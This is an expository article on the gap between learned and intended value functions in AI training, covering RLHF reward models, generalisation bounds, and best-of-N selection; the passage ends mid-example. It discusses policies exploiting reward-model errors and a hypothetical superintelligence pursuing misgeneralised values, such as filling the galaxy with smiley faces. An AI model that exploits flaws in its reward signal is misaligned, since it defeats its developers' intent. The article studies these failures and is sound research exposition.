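# Finite training data and the gap between learned and intended values

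## What does it mean for a learned value function to differ from the intended one?

In AI alignment research, a value function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, higher for better. Nobody knows how to write such a rule by hand to capture what people want, so value learning tries to get it into an AI system by training the system on examples of what people want. The intended value function scores outcomes the way the people training the system would want. The learned value function is the scoring the system has after training, which may sit in a separate network or show only in how the system behaves. Any set of examples is finite, but the range of outcomes a system may have to score has no practical limit, so the two functions can agree on every example and still differ on other outcomes.

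In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) represents a person's values as a function V, which pairs each outcome with a number for how the person would judge it on encountering it. A system that learns from this person forms its own version, V′. But people reveal their judgements of only some outcomes, and V′ can match V perfectly on those and still differ on the rest. For example, de Font-Reaulx would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to show this by running away from one.

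He thinks a system could work this out. Most things matter to people because they affect a few more basic things, such as health, so a system that knew the basic values and understood cause and effect could derive the scorpion judgement without seeing an example of it. That seems right about scorpions, but it assumes the system already has the basic values correct, and it has to learn those from examples too.

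In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, "value function" instead means the total reward that an agent can expect from a given point onward if it keeps to a given way of acting. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, applies the term to the expected reward of a whole way of acting, minus a penalty. The closest reinforcement learning term to "intended value function" is "reward function", the function that assigns the rewards.

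### How the worry arose

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed a way to make very intelligent machines safe. He distrusted fixed laws like Asimov's, which he thought would always be ambiguous. He suggested training fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more capable machines as their basic values. He saw some of the danger, warning that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn that the deaths of unhappy people raised the average.

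Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the proposal as a cautionary example in a book chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligence wired to that network might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard read a draft of the chapter and objected in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that the story requires a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a face.

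Yudkowsky (2006) replied to this objection in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, saying that Hibbard was measuring stupidity by distance from what the programmers had in mind. A trained system does not reject its scoring rule for failing to capture what the programmers intended, because it uses that rule to choose what to do. And while the system is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to label one "not a smile".

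Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* separates two abilities that Hibbard's objection conflated: telling two pictures apart, which is easy, and deciding which side of a line a new picture belongs on, which is harder because the line exists only relative to somebody's purposes. If the training set has smiles marked positive, and frowns, cats, boats and cars marked negative, a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits those labels perfectly, and so does a rule that excludes them. Which rule the learner ends up with depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take $2^{65{,}536}$ forms, and there are $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways to sort those forms into two classes. A learner with no inductive bias would need a label for every possible image to single out one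 of those ways.

The same essay retells a story, which Yudkowsky says may not be true, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of them, and it classified the other half without a mistake. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. All the tank photographs were from cloudy days and all the others were from sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Holding back half the photographs was good practice, but it could not have caught the error, because the weather also matched the presence of tanks in that half.

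*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) turned the dispute into a research agenda and reported that Hibbard had by then acknowledged the flaw. LessWrong's *value learning* page credits the idea of an agent that learns what to value to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Soares imagines a system that models the world, rates each outcome it could bring about, and acts to achieve the highest-rated one. Labelled examples adjust the ratings, a process he calls inductive value learning. If the training data shows happy people, rated high, and people suffering pointlessly, rated low, the simplest pattern may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are good. Animatronic puppets would fit that pattern. To rule it out, the training data would have had to include such puppets with a low rating, and it is hard to think of every such omission in advance.

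One remedy is to have the system notice when its examples give no guidance and ask for help. Taylor et al. (2016) call this "inductive ambiguity identification" and list it among eight research topics. Soares doubts this would be easy. He imagines a learner that spends its first week asking whether wind patterns matter and its second asking about differences in elevation, and that doesn't ask whether people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest.

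It can also be unclear what the labels refer to. If programmers define diamond by counting carbon atoms, and the system later switches to a model of physics based on protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find any carbon atoms to count.

Other researchers were more hopeful. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) begins by assuming that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". It draws an analogy with image recognition, where nobody can define a cat in code either, but networks learn to recognise cats given enough labelled pictures.

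### Learning values from comparisons

Soares's labelled outcomes are the simplest kind of data to think about. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists several kinds used in practice: demonstrations, numerical ratings, critiques, feedback in ordinary language, and comparisons.

A demonstration is an example of the task done well, such as a model answer to a question. A system can imitate the demonstration, or it can try to infer the goal behind it, as inverse reinforcement learning does. *What is ambitious value learning?* explains that inferring the goal is attractive because an imitator can at best match human performance, whereas a system that had learned what people care about could pursue it better than they can. But the inference is unreliable. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a shopper who takes a tin of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may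 want tuna and have misread the tin.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, observe that choosing the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, especially for qualities like tone or harmlessness that have no single correct form. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers train a language model on demonstrations, collect comparisons to train a reward model (a network that scores answers), and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Lambert (2025), in a book of the same title, describes RLHF as one part of present-day training, alongside methods that reward answers a program can check. He calls RLHF's reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

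As a running example, suppose a developer with a working assistant collects 100,000 comparisons of its answers. Each comparison consists of a user's prompt, two answers, and an annotator's choice between them. In a real comparison that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset called PRISM, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, says that this was correct at the model's last update, and advises checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second. The label records this preference but not the reason for it, which could have been accuracy, caution, politeness or length.

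To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model takes the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ to be

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the 100,000 recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding five points to both doesn't change either answer's chance of winning, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the scores.

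The reward model is usually a language model itself. Developers take one that has already trained on a great deal of text and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Text is therefore also an indirect source of learned values, because it shapes the features that the scores build on, and with them the inductive bias. This somewhat weakens the smiley-face story, since a model trained on much of the internet presumably represents the difference between a face and a drawing of one. The comparisons and the training still determine whether the score depends on that difference.

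The last step changes the assistant's policy, which is the rule by which a system chooses its actions or answers. For a language model, the policy is a probability for each possible answer to each prompt. The developer looks for a policy $\pi$ that makes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

as large as possible on average over prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the number $\tau$ sets how heavy the penalty is. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. Suppose the new policy gives only answers from the best-scoring one per cent of what the old policy would have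 produced, in the same proportions among themselves. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6.

Researchers often use this number to gauge optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training has selected the policy for high scores. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from where it started and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

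### Five sources of mismatch

Suppose a reward model scores a confident wrong answer above a cautious right one. Five faults could cause this: too few samples, a function class that does not contain the right function, labels that misreport what people want, data that fit more than one target, and use on cases unlike the training data. Collecting another 100,000 comparisons in the same way would help with the shortage of samples and with annotators' careless slips, but it would do little or nothing for the rest.

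Even a large dataset can have too few examples of a particular kind. Perhaps only thirty of the 100,000 prompts ask about drug doses, so the function's scores on such questions depend heavily on which thirty were sampled. Training error is the function's average error on the examples it was fitted to, and expected error is its average error on fresh examples from the same source. Expected error minus training error is the generalisation gap in the statistical sense. Under independent sampling, where training and test cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, this gap shrinks as the number of examples grows, provided the set of candidate functions is not too rich. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a bound of this type for reward models. In practice, both errors count disagreements with the labels. The gap between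 learned and intended values is broader, and it can be large even when both errors are small.

More data cannot help if the reward model cannot represent the right function. For example, if the model computes its score from a summary of each answer, two answers with the same summary get the same score, however many annotators tell them apart. A bigger network may fix that, but not a limit that comes from the Bradley-Terry model itself, which gives each answer to a prompt one number. If most annotators prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, no three numbers can reproduce those majorities. This kind of fault can often be detected, because the training error tends to stay higher than the noise in the labels would explain.

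Labels can also misrepresent the intended values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements made under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, by annotators who may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Random errors average out over a large dataset, but a bias that annotators share does not, and more comparisons only make the reward model reproduce it more exactly. The worst case is a bias confined to certain topics. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) argues that when feedback is biased in some subset of contexts, a learner with a limited number of queries may be unable to detect the bias, though it can recover if something flags those contexts.

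Even correctly labeled data can fit more than one value function. If a dataset has 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, and the more accurate answer is always the longer one, then "prefer accuracy" and "prefer length" explain every choice equally well. A small dataset also fits many functions, but when the wrong ones fit only by chance, more data from the same process will rule them out. More data won't help if that process always makes the more accurate answer longer. In that case the intended function is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of that kind would not single it out. Different comparisons could begin to distinguish the two rules, such as one between a short accurate answer and a long false one.

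The remaining fault is distribution shift, which means using the learned function on cases unlike its training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives it a separate term from sampling error, which would remain even without the shift. RLHF produces some shift by design, because the annotators compared answers from the starting policy, and the reward model then has to score answers from a policy that training has pushed towards high scores. Coverage is how well the comparisons represent those new answers. Poor coverage also turns ambiguity in the data into actual mistakes. In the tank story, sorting by "tank" or by "cloudy" gave the same result on all 200 photographs, so it didn't matter which the network had learned until somebody photographed a tank in the sun.

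## What does a low training error guarantee?

Suppose the developer in the running example trains a reward model on the 100,000 comparisons, and it disagrees with the annotators on 10% of them. Statistical learning theory gives an upper limit on how much worse the model will do on new comparisons, provided they come from the same source.

The easy case is a rule that somebody wrote down before seeing any data, such as "prefer the longer answer". Under independent sampling, each comparison is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with a fixed probability, which is the rule's expected error. The training error is the share of wrong tosses in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far that share can stray from the underlying probability. Writing $L(h)$ for the expected error of a function $h$ and $\hat L(h)$ for its training error on $n$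 comparisons,

$$P\big(|\hat L(h) - L(h)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 100,000 comparisons, there is at most a 1% chance that the two errors differ by more than about 0.005.

A trained reward model is a harder case, because training selects it for its low training error. If a million functions guess at random on 20 comparisons, about one of them will match all 20 choices by luck. A procedure that minimizes training error will pick that function, even though its expected error on new comparisons is still 50%.

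To allow for selection, theorists use the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Let $H$ be the class of candidate functions that training chooses from, and $|H|$ their number. The chance that any of them has a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the basic bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

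$$L(h) \le \hat L(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Since this holds for all the functions at once, it holds for whichever one training picks, and it doesn't matter how training picks it.

For a class of $2^{1000}$ functions and $\delta = 1\%$, $\ln|H|$ is about 693 and $\ln(2/\delta)$ is about 5.3. With 100,000 comparisons, the square root is about 0.059, so a training error of 10% implies an expected error of at most about 16%. With 10 million comparisons, a hundred times more data, the square root is ten times smaller, about 0.0059. The size of the class has a fairly small effect. Squaring it, to $2^{2000}$ functions, raises the square root at 100,000 comparisons only from 0.059 to 0.083.

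A training error of exactly zero gives a tighter bound on expected error. A function whose expected error exceeds $\varepsilon$ gets $n$ independent comparisons right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is below $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The same union bound limits the expected error to $(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, or about 0.007 in the example with 100,000 comparisons. But human labels are noisy, so a reward model from a small class will rarely match all of them.

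### Infinite classes

If a reward model's parameters can take any real value, the class is infinite and the basic bound is useless. But even an infinite class can produce only a finite number of patterns of answers on a finite set of examples. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, limits how fast that number grows as examples are added.

A class shatters a set of examples if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some function in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the class of all rules of the form "accept an answer if it is longer than $t$ words" has a VC dimension of 1, even though there are infinitely many values of $t$. It shatters any single answer, but it can't shatter two, because no threshold accepts the shorter one and rejects the longer one.

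A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $n$ examples in at most $(en/d)^d$ ways, if $n$ is at least $d$. With $d = 1000$ and 100,000 examples, that is at most about $10^{2434}$ of the roughly $10^{30103}$ possible labelings. Up to constants, the logarithm of this limit can replace $\ln|H|$ in the basic bound, so the allowance shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{d/n}$. If the VC dimension is infinite, no learning method can guarantee a low error on every distribution from a finite sample.

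### Choosing one good answer

VC dimension measures how hard it is to label every answer correctly, but an assistant only has to give one good answer. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, worked out how much data this easier task takes.

In this setting, a reward function marks each answer to a prompt as acceptable (1) or not (0). The true reward function is unknown but belongs to a known class. A reference policy, such as a language model before alignment training, gives an acceptable answer to almost any prompt with at least some fixed probability $\gamma$. The learner sees a sample of prompts, each with $k$ labeled answers from the reference policy. It then gets a new prompt with $k$ new answers from the same policy and must pick an acceptable one. The class is "alignment learnable" if some learner, given suitable finite numbers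 of answers and training prompts, can make its failure rate as low as desired, with confidence as high as desired, whichever function in the class is the true one.

To determine which classes of reward functions are learnable, they changed the definition of shattering. A class shatters a set of triples, each made of a prompt and two answers, if, for every way of choosing one winner in each triple, some reward function in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the largest number of triples the class shatters. Their main theorem is that a class is alignment learnable exactly when this dimension is finite.

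In one of the paper's examples, the VC dimension is infinite and the alignment dimension is 0. Every prompt has two possible answers, a cautious one that is always acceptable and a confident one that is acceptable on some prompts but not others, with no pattern. The VC dimension is infinite because labels on some prompts carry no information about the confident answer on the rest. The alignment dimension is 0 because no function in the class ever rejects the cautious answer. A learner can do well with no training data by picking the cautious answer if it is on offer and the confident one otherwise. With enough answers to choose from, at least one is very likely to be acceptable. A reward function with zero training error can do badly, because it may wrongly accept the confident answer on every prompt outside the training data and so fail to distinguish it from the cautious one.

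When the dimension is finite, the proof supplies a method. The learner trains a comparator to pick the better of two answers, uses it to compare every pair of candidates, and returns the answer with the most wins. If the reference policy gives an acceptable answer half the time and the developer will tolerate a 5% failure rate, eight candidates are enough. Eight candidates form 28 pairs, and the proof requires the comparator's error rate on a random pair to be below about 0.1% for the whole tournament to be reliable. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the sufficient number of training prompts is proportional to the dimension and to $k^2$, and inversely proportional to the tolerated failure rate.

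When the dimension is infinite, the training data always leaves out some shattered triples. For each of these, some functions in the class rank one answer higher and others rank the other higher, so the learner can do no better than guess at random.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The labels contain no mistakes, the true reward is binary and belongs to the class, and the test answers come from the same reference policy as the training answers. The learner selects answers from a list rather than writing its own. Most RLHF instead learns real-valued rewards from preferences between two answers, which Hanneke and colleagues list as an open problem. They also compute the dimension only for a few classes constructed as examples, so the theorem doesn't determine how many comparisons a real reward model needs.

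### Which comparisons the data contain

Some bounds for RLHF-style data rely on more specific assumptions. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and that the true scores belong to the class. They measure success by the share of test pairs that the learned scores order correctly.

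Two answers stay in the right order as long as the error in their estimated score difference is smaller than the true difference, called the margin. If one answer truly scores three points more than another, an error of two points won't change their order, but the same error can reverse a pair that is one point apart. Pairs with wide margins therefore need less data to be ranked correctly.

The size of the error depends on which answers annotators compared. Suppose a prompt has four answers, and annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never an answer from one pair with an answer from the other. Adding five points to both A and B leaves the fit to the data unchanged but may reverse the order of A and C. Pukdee and colleagues measure this weakness with a connectivity degree, $\lambda$. For any two score functions in the class, they divide how much the two disagree about score differences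 on the compared pairs by how much they disagree on the test cases, and $\lambda$ is the smallest value this ratio can take. It is near zero if two functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons and still differ widely on the test cases. In the simplest case, where every answer has its own free score, $\lambda$ is a standard measure from graph theory of how well connected a network is, and it is zero if the network splits into separate pieces.

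Their accuracy bound combines the two quantities. For any threshold $t$, with high probability,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge P(\text{margin} \ge t) - \frac{D \cdot \text{Comp}}{t^2\,\lambda},$$

where $D$ is a constant and Comp is a measure of the richness of the class that typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The number of comparisons needed to hold the subtracted term fixed therefore grows like $1/(t^4\lambda^2)$. Halving the connectivity quadruples it, and halving the margin multiplies it by sixteen. These are worst-case rates, and real data may be kinder.

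To see whether the quantities matter in practice, Pukdee and colleagues trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four on prompts from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, using labels from a separate reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
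| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety and cover the test's general questions poorly. SHP, which has the best connectivity, gives higher accuracy than either, despite its narrower margins. Four datasets are weak evidence, though, and the two measures don't fully predict accuracy. HH-RLHF has wider margins and better connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy.

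A developer can't always improve both margins and connectivity at once. In a common way of making preference data, a model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the pipeline pairs it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses a slightly simplified version and finds that margins grow linearly with $N$ while connectivity tends to fall. When $N$ is large, almost every comparison involves one of the best answers, so the data contain little information about how to rank the middling ones. On synthetic data, larger values of $N$ worked better when comparisons were scarce, but at 131,072 comparisons $N = 2$ outperformed $N = 8$ by up to ten percentage points.

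This reversal did not appear on UltraFeedback prompts, where 2,048 comparisons with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with $N = 2$. The larger $N$ therefore needed a quarter as many labels but twice as many generated answers.

In the simplified version of the same analysis, the scores that training approaches as data grow rank the answers correctly, but $N$ and the mix of candidate answers determine the gaps between scores. When each individual answer is rare, as with most language model output, collecting the data with $N = 16$ instead of $N = 2$ makes the gap between two answers' scores roughly fifteen times as large, even though people's opinions of those answers are the same.

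### More comparisons or more raters

The bounds so far treat the comparisons as independent draws. If the 100,000 comparisons come from 100 annotators, they are not independent, because the thousand from each person all reflect that person's taste.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived a bound for this case. Suppose $R$ raters, drawn at random from the population of interest, each judge $c$ comparisons. For a function fixed in advance, and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the training loss and the expected loss differ, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by at most

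$$\frac{1}{3R}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,R\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{c} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln(2/\delta).$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same rater, averaged over raters, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. The number of comparisons per rater, $c$, divides only $V_{\text{within}}$. As $c$ grows without limit, the $V_{\text{within}}$ term vanishes and the bound approaches a positive constant. The bound goes to zero only as the number of raters grows.

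For illustration, let $V_{\text{within}}$ be 0.09, $V_{\text{between}}$ 0.01 and $\delta$ 1%. With 100 raters and 1,000 comparisons each, the bound is about 0.055. Collecting a thousand times as many comparisons from the same 100 people leaves it at 0.055 to three decimal places. Spreading the original 100,000 comparisons over 10,000 people, ten each, lowers the bound to 0.0047, and collecting one comparison from each of 100,000 people lowers it to 0.0033. For a fixed number of comparisons, one per rater always minimises the bound.

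To extend the result to a function that training picks from a class, Barreto and colleagues add a measure of the class's size to $g$. The result still depends on raters and comparisons in the same form. They tested the idea with artificial raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text. Their model, which learns separate weights for each rater, got better at predicting the preferences of 500 unseen users as the number of training raters rose.

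Recruiting 100,000 people for one judgement each is seldom practical. But if raters disagree a lot, the number of raters is a better guide to a preference dataset's statistical weight than the number of comparisons. The raters also have to be a random sample of the people whose values the system should learn, and a pool of hired contractors may not be.

### Bounds for large networks

For a modern reward model, the basic bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. With 100,000 comparisons, the square root in the bound comes to about 666, but an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. It would take more than 44 billion comparisons to bring the square root below 1.

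Bounds based on VC dimension don't make low training error a useful guarantee for very flexible networks. If a network can fit any labelling of its training examples, it shatters them, so its VC dimension is at least the number of examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) says that such classical bounds are vacuous for language models largely because the models have so many parameters. Yet large networks often do well on fresh examples, so the bounds must be missing something about which functions training finds.

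The union bound gave each function an equal share, $\delta/|H|$, of the permitted chance of failure, but the shares can differ as long as they are fixed before seeing the data and add up to at most $\delta$. One way to set them is to use a code that writes every function as a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another, and to give a function with a $b$-bit description the share $\delta\,2^{-b}$. These shares add up to at most $\delta$, and $b \ln 2$ replaces $\ln|H|$ in the basic bound. A function with a 1,000-bit description gets the same 0.059 as before, even if the class is enormous.

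This is the simplest PAC-Bayes bound. In the general form, the learner starts with a probability distribution over functions, chosen before seeing the data, and the penalty is the KL divergence from that distribution to the one the learner ends up with.

Billions of parameters don't compress to a few thousand bits, but the bound needs to cover only what the labelled data could have influenced. If a developer fine-tunes an existing model, only the change needs to be described. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied this to safety judges, language models that classify an assistant's answer as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned five existing judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets.

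LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune a network by training few parameters, adds small matrices to its weights. On BeaverTails, the largest dataset, with 300,567 examples, describing those matrices took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Even with 0.8 million bits, the square root in the simple bound would be about 0.96. Lamb and colleagues' most compact method adjusts as few as one number per layer and rounds each to two bits, so the whole change to one 8-billion-parameter judge fits in 80 bits, which makes the square root about 0.01.

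Using a tighter formula than this one, they certified error rates of at most 17% to 23% on BeaverTails, depending on the judge. The bound for ordinary LoRA was 100%, which guarantees nothing. The compact judges' error rates on test data were 2 to 7 percentage points higher. The certificates depended much more on the length of the description than on the size of the network, and some were informative with only 792 examples. A guarantee that a safety filter errs on no more than about a fifth of cases is modest, but still a large advance on having none.

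Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did something similar for models trained on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. The accuracy they could guarantee came within 6% to 11% of the accuracy the fine-tuned models achieved. They first trained a model with ordinary LoRA, then trained a highly compressed one to imitate it. The bound still holds because it depends only on the final function, not on how it was found.

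For language models trained from scratch, *Requential Coding* (2026) reports bounds that get tighter as the model gets larger on a fixed amount of data. Those bounds apply to predicting text, not judging answers, but they are further evidence that parameter count is a poor measure of how freely a model could have fitted its data.

A developer who only wants to estimate the expected error can do so more easily with held-out data. If 10,000 labelled comparisons are kept out of training, the reward model is fixed before it is tested on them, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with no penalty for the size of the model class. With 99% confidence, the error on those comparisons is within about 0.016 of the expected error, for a network of any size. Lamb and colleagues accept that held-out data give valid guarantees, but they object that labelled safety data are often too scarce to set aside and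 that a held-out score offers little insight into why a model generalises.

### The content of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only the average error, whether it comes from a class size, a description length or a held-out set. An allowance of 0.059 permits 5,900 extra mistakes per 100,000 comparisons, and they can fall anywhere. Suppose, as before, that thirty prompts in 100,000 ask about drug doses. A reward model could rank every pair of responses to those prompts in the wrong order and raise its average error by only 0.0003. For the class of $2^{1000}$ functions, reducing the allowance to 0.0003 would take about 3.9 billion comparisons. The average also gives dangerous and trivial mistakes the same weight.

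The guarantee bounds the average error over the distribution that supplied the sample. Lamb and colleagues' certificates hold for one fixed source of answers, and the developer needs a new certificate after changing the model that writes the answers, its sampling settings, its system prompt or the mix of prompts. RLHF changes the model that writes the answers, so a bound on the reward model's error does not carry over to the trained assistant's answers.

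Expected error measures disagreement with the labels, so it can be zero for a reward model that reproduces every mistake its annotators reliably make.

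## Why can a function that is accurate on average still choose badly?

A reward model's expected error is an average over typical answers, but RLHF selects for the ones that score highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. If very good answers are rare, overrated ones can make up most of the answers selected, even though the reward model seldom overrates anything.

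A short calculation limits how much selection can raise the error. Take one prompt, and let $e(y)$ be the size of the reward model's error on answer $y$, which is never negative. Let $\mu(y)$ be the probability of that answer in the data and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the new policy. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y)$ turns an average over the policy's answers into an average over the data:

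$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y) \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[e(y)], \qquad C = \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

The error under the policy is at most $C$ times the error under the data, where $C$ is the largest factor by which the policy has raised the probability of any answer. The same bound holds on average over many prompts if the mix of prompts stays the same and $C$ is the largest such factor across all of them.

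Suppose the reward model badly overrates 0.1% of the answers in the data. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which the new policy makes any answer more likely than it is in the data. If $C$ is 20, the policy gives overrated answers at most 2% of the time. If $C$ is 1,000, the bound is 100%, which is useless. If the policy can give an answer that never occurs in the data, $C$ is infinite. A small $C$ is therefore one precise form of good coverage.

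The bound is exact when all the errors fall on the answers whose probability rose by the full factor $C$. This would be very unlikely if the policy changed at random. Training on the scores makes it much more likely, because overrating an answer raises its probability and underrating it lowers its probability.

### Picking the best of many answers

Best-of-$N$ selection uses a reward model without any further training. The assistant draws $N$ answers from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is bad, such as a fluent reply that gets a drug dose wrong by a factor of ten, but the reward model scores it above all the others. A single draw returns it 0.01% of the time. With more draws, the assistant returns it whenever it turns up at all, which happens with probability

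$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^N.$$

The reward model judges 99.99% of the starting policy's outputs correctly. For the same model, the chance of drawing at least one output it misjudges is about 1% for 100 draws, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000.

In this setting $C$ is at most $N$. The assistant can return an answer only if it is among the draws, and by the union bound the chance of that is at most $N$ times its chance in a single draw. The bad answer's probability comes close to this limit as long as the answer rarely turns up twice. It is 99.5 times as likely with 100 draws as with one, and about 6,300 times as likely with 10,000. The limit is reassuring when $N$ is small, since picking the best of ten answers can't raise a one-in-10,000 risk above one in 1,000.

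For best-of-$N$, the standard formula for the KL divergence from the starting policy is

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper limit on the divergence, although earlier work had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) in this case, but the formula's value grows without limit as draws are added. For long text the formula is nearly exact, because each answer is so rare that the draws hardly ever repeat.

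The formula gives a KL divergence of 3.6 for 100 draws and 8.2 for 10,000, but over the same range the bad answer becomes more than 60 times as likely. This is because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $N$, while the probability of a rare, overrated answer can grow with $N$ itself.

Root-mean-square error gives large mistakes more weight than average error does, and when error is measured this way, the penalty for selection grows with $\sqrt{N}$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that on some problems best-of-$N$ falls short of the best policy by at least about $0.17\sqrt{N}$ times the reward model's root-mean-square error, so quadrupling the number of draws doubles the guaranteed shortfall.

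### An estimate that converges and a policy that fails

More comparisons reduce the average error, but even a very large dataset doesn't necessarily make selection safe, as *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) showed. The paper assumes that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and that an answer's true score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. In a language model, these features could be the outputs of the second-to-last layer, which leaves only the final layer's weights to learn. The learner fits the weights to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, the usual method.

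This estimate converges. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its root-mean-square error in score differences, over the pairs that annotators compared, is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The constant grows quickly with the range of possible scores, but for a fixed range the error goes to zero as the number of comparisons $n$ grows.

A policy that picks the highest-scoring answer can still fail. In the paper's example, the scores of four possible answers depend on two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, whose true values are $-1$ and $0.1$. The data consist of $n-1$ comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C.

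| Answer | Score | True score | Learned score if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $w_1 + w_2$ | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| B | $w_1$ | −1.0 | about 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | $w_2$ | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

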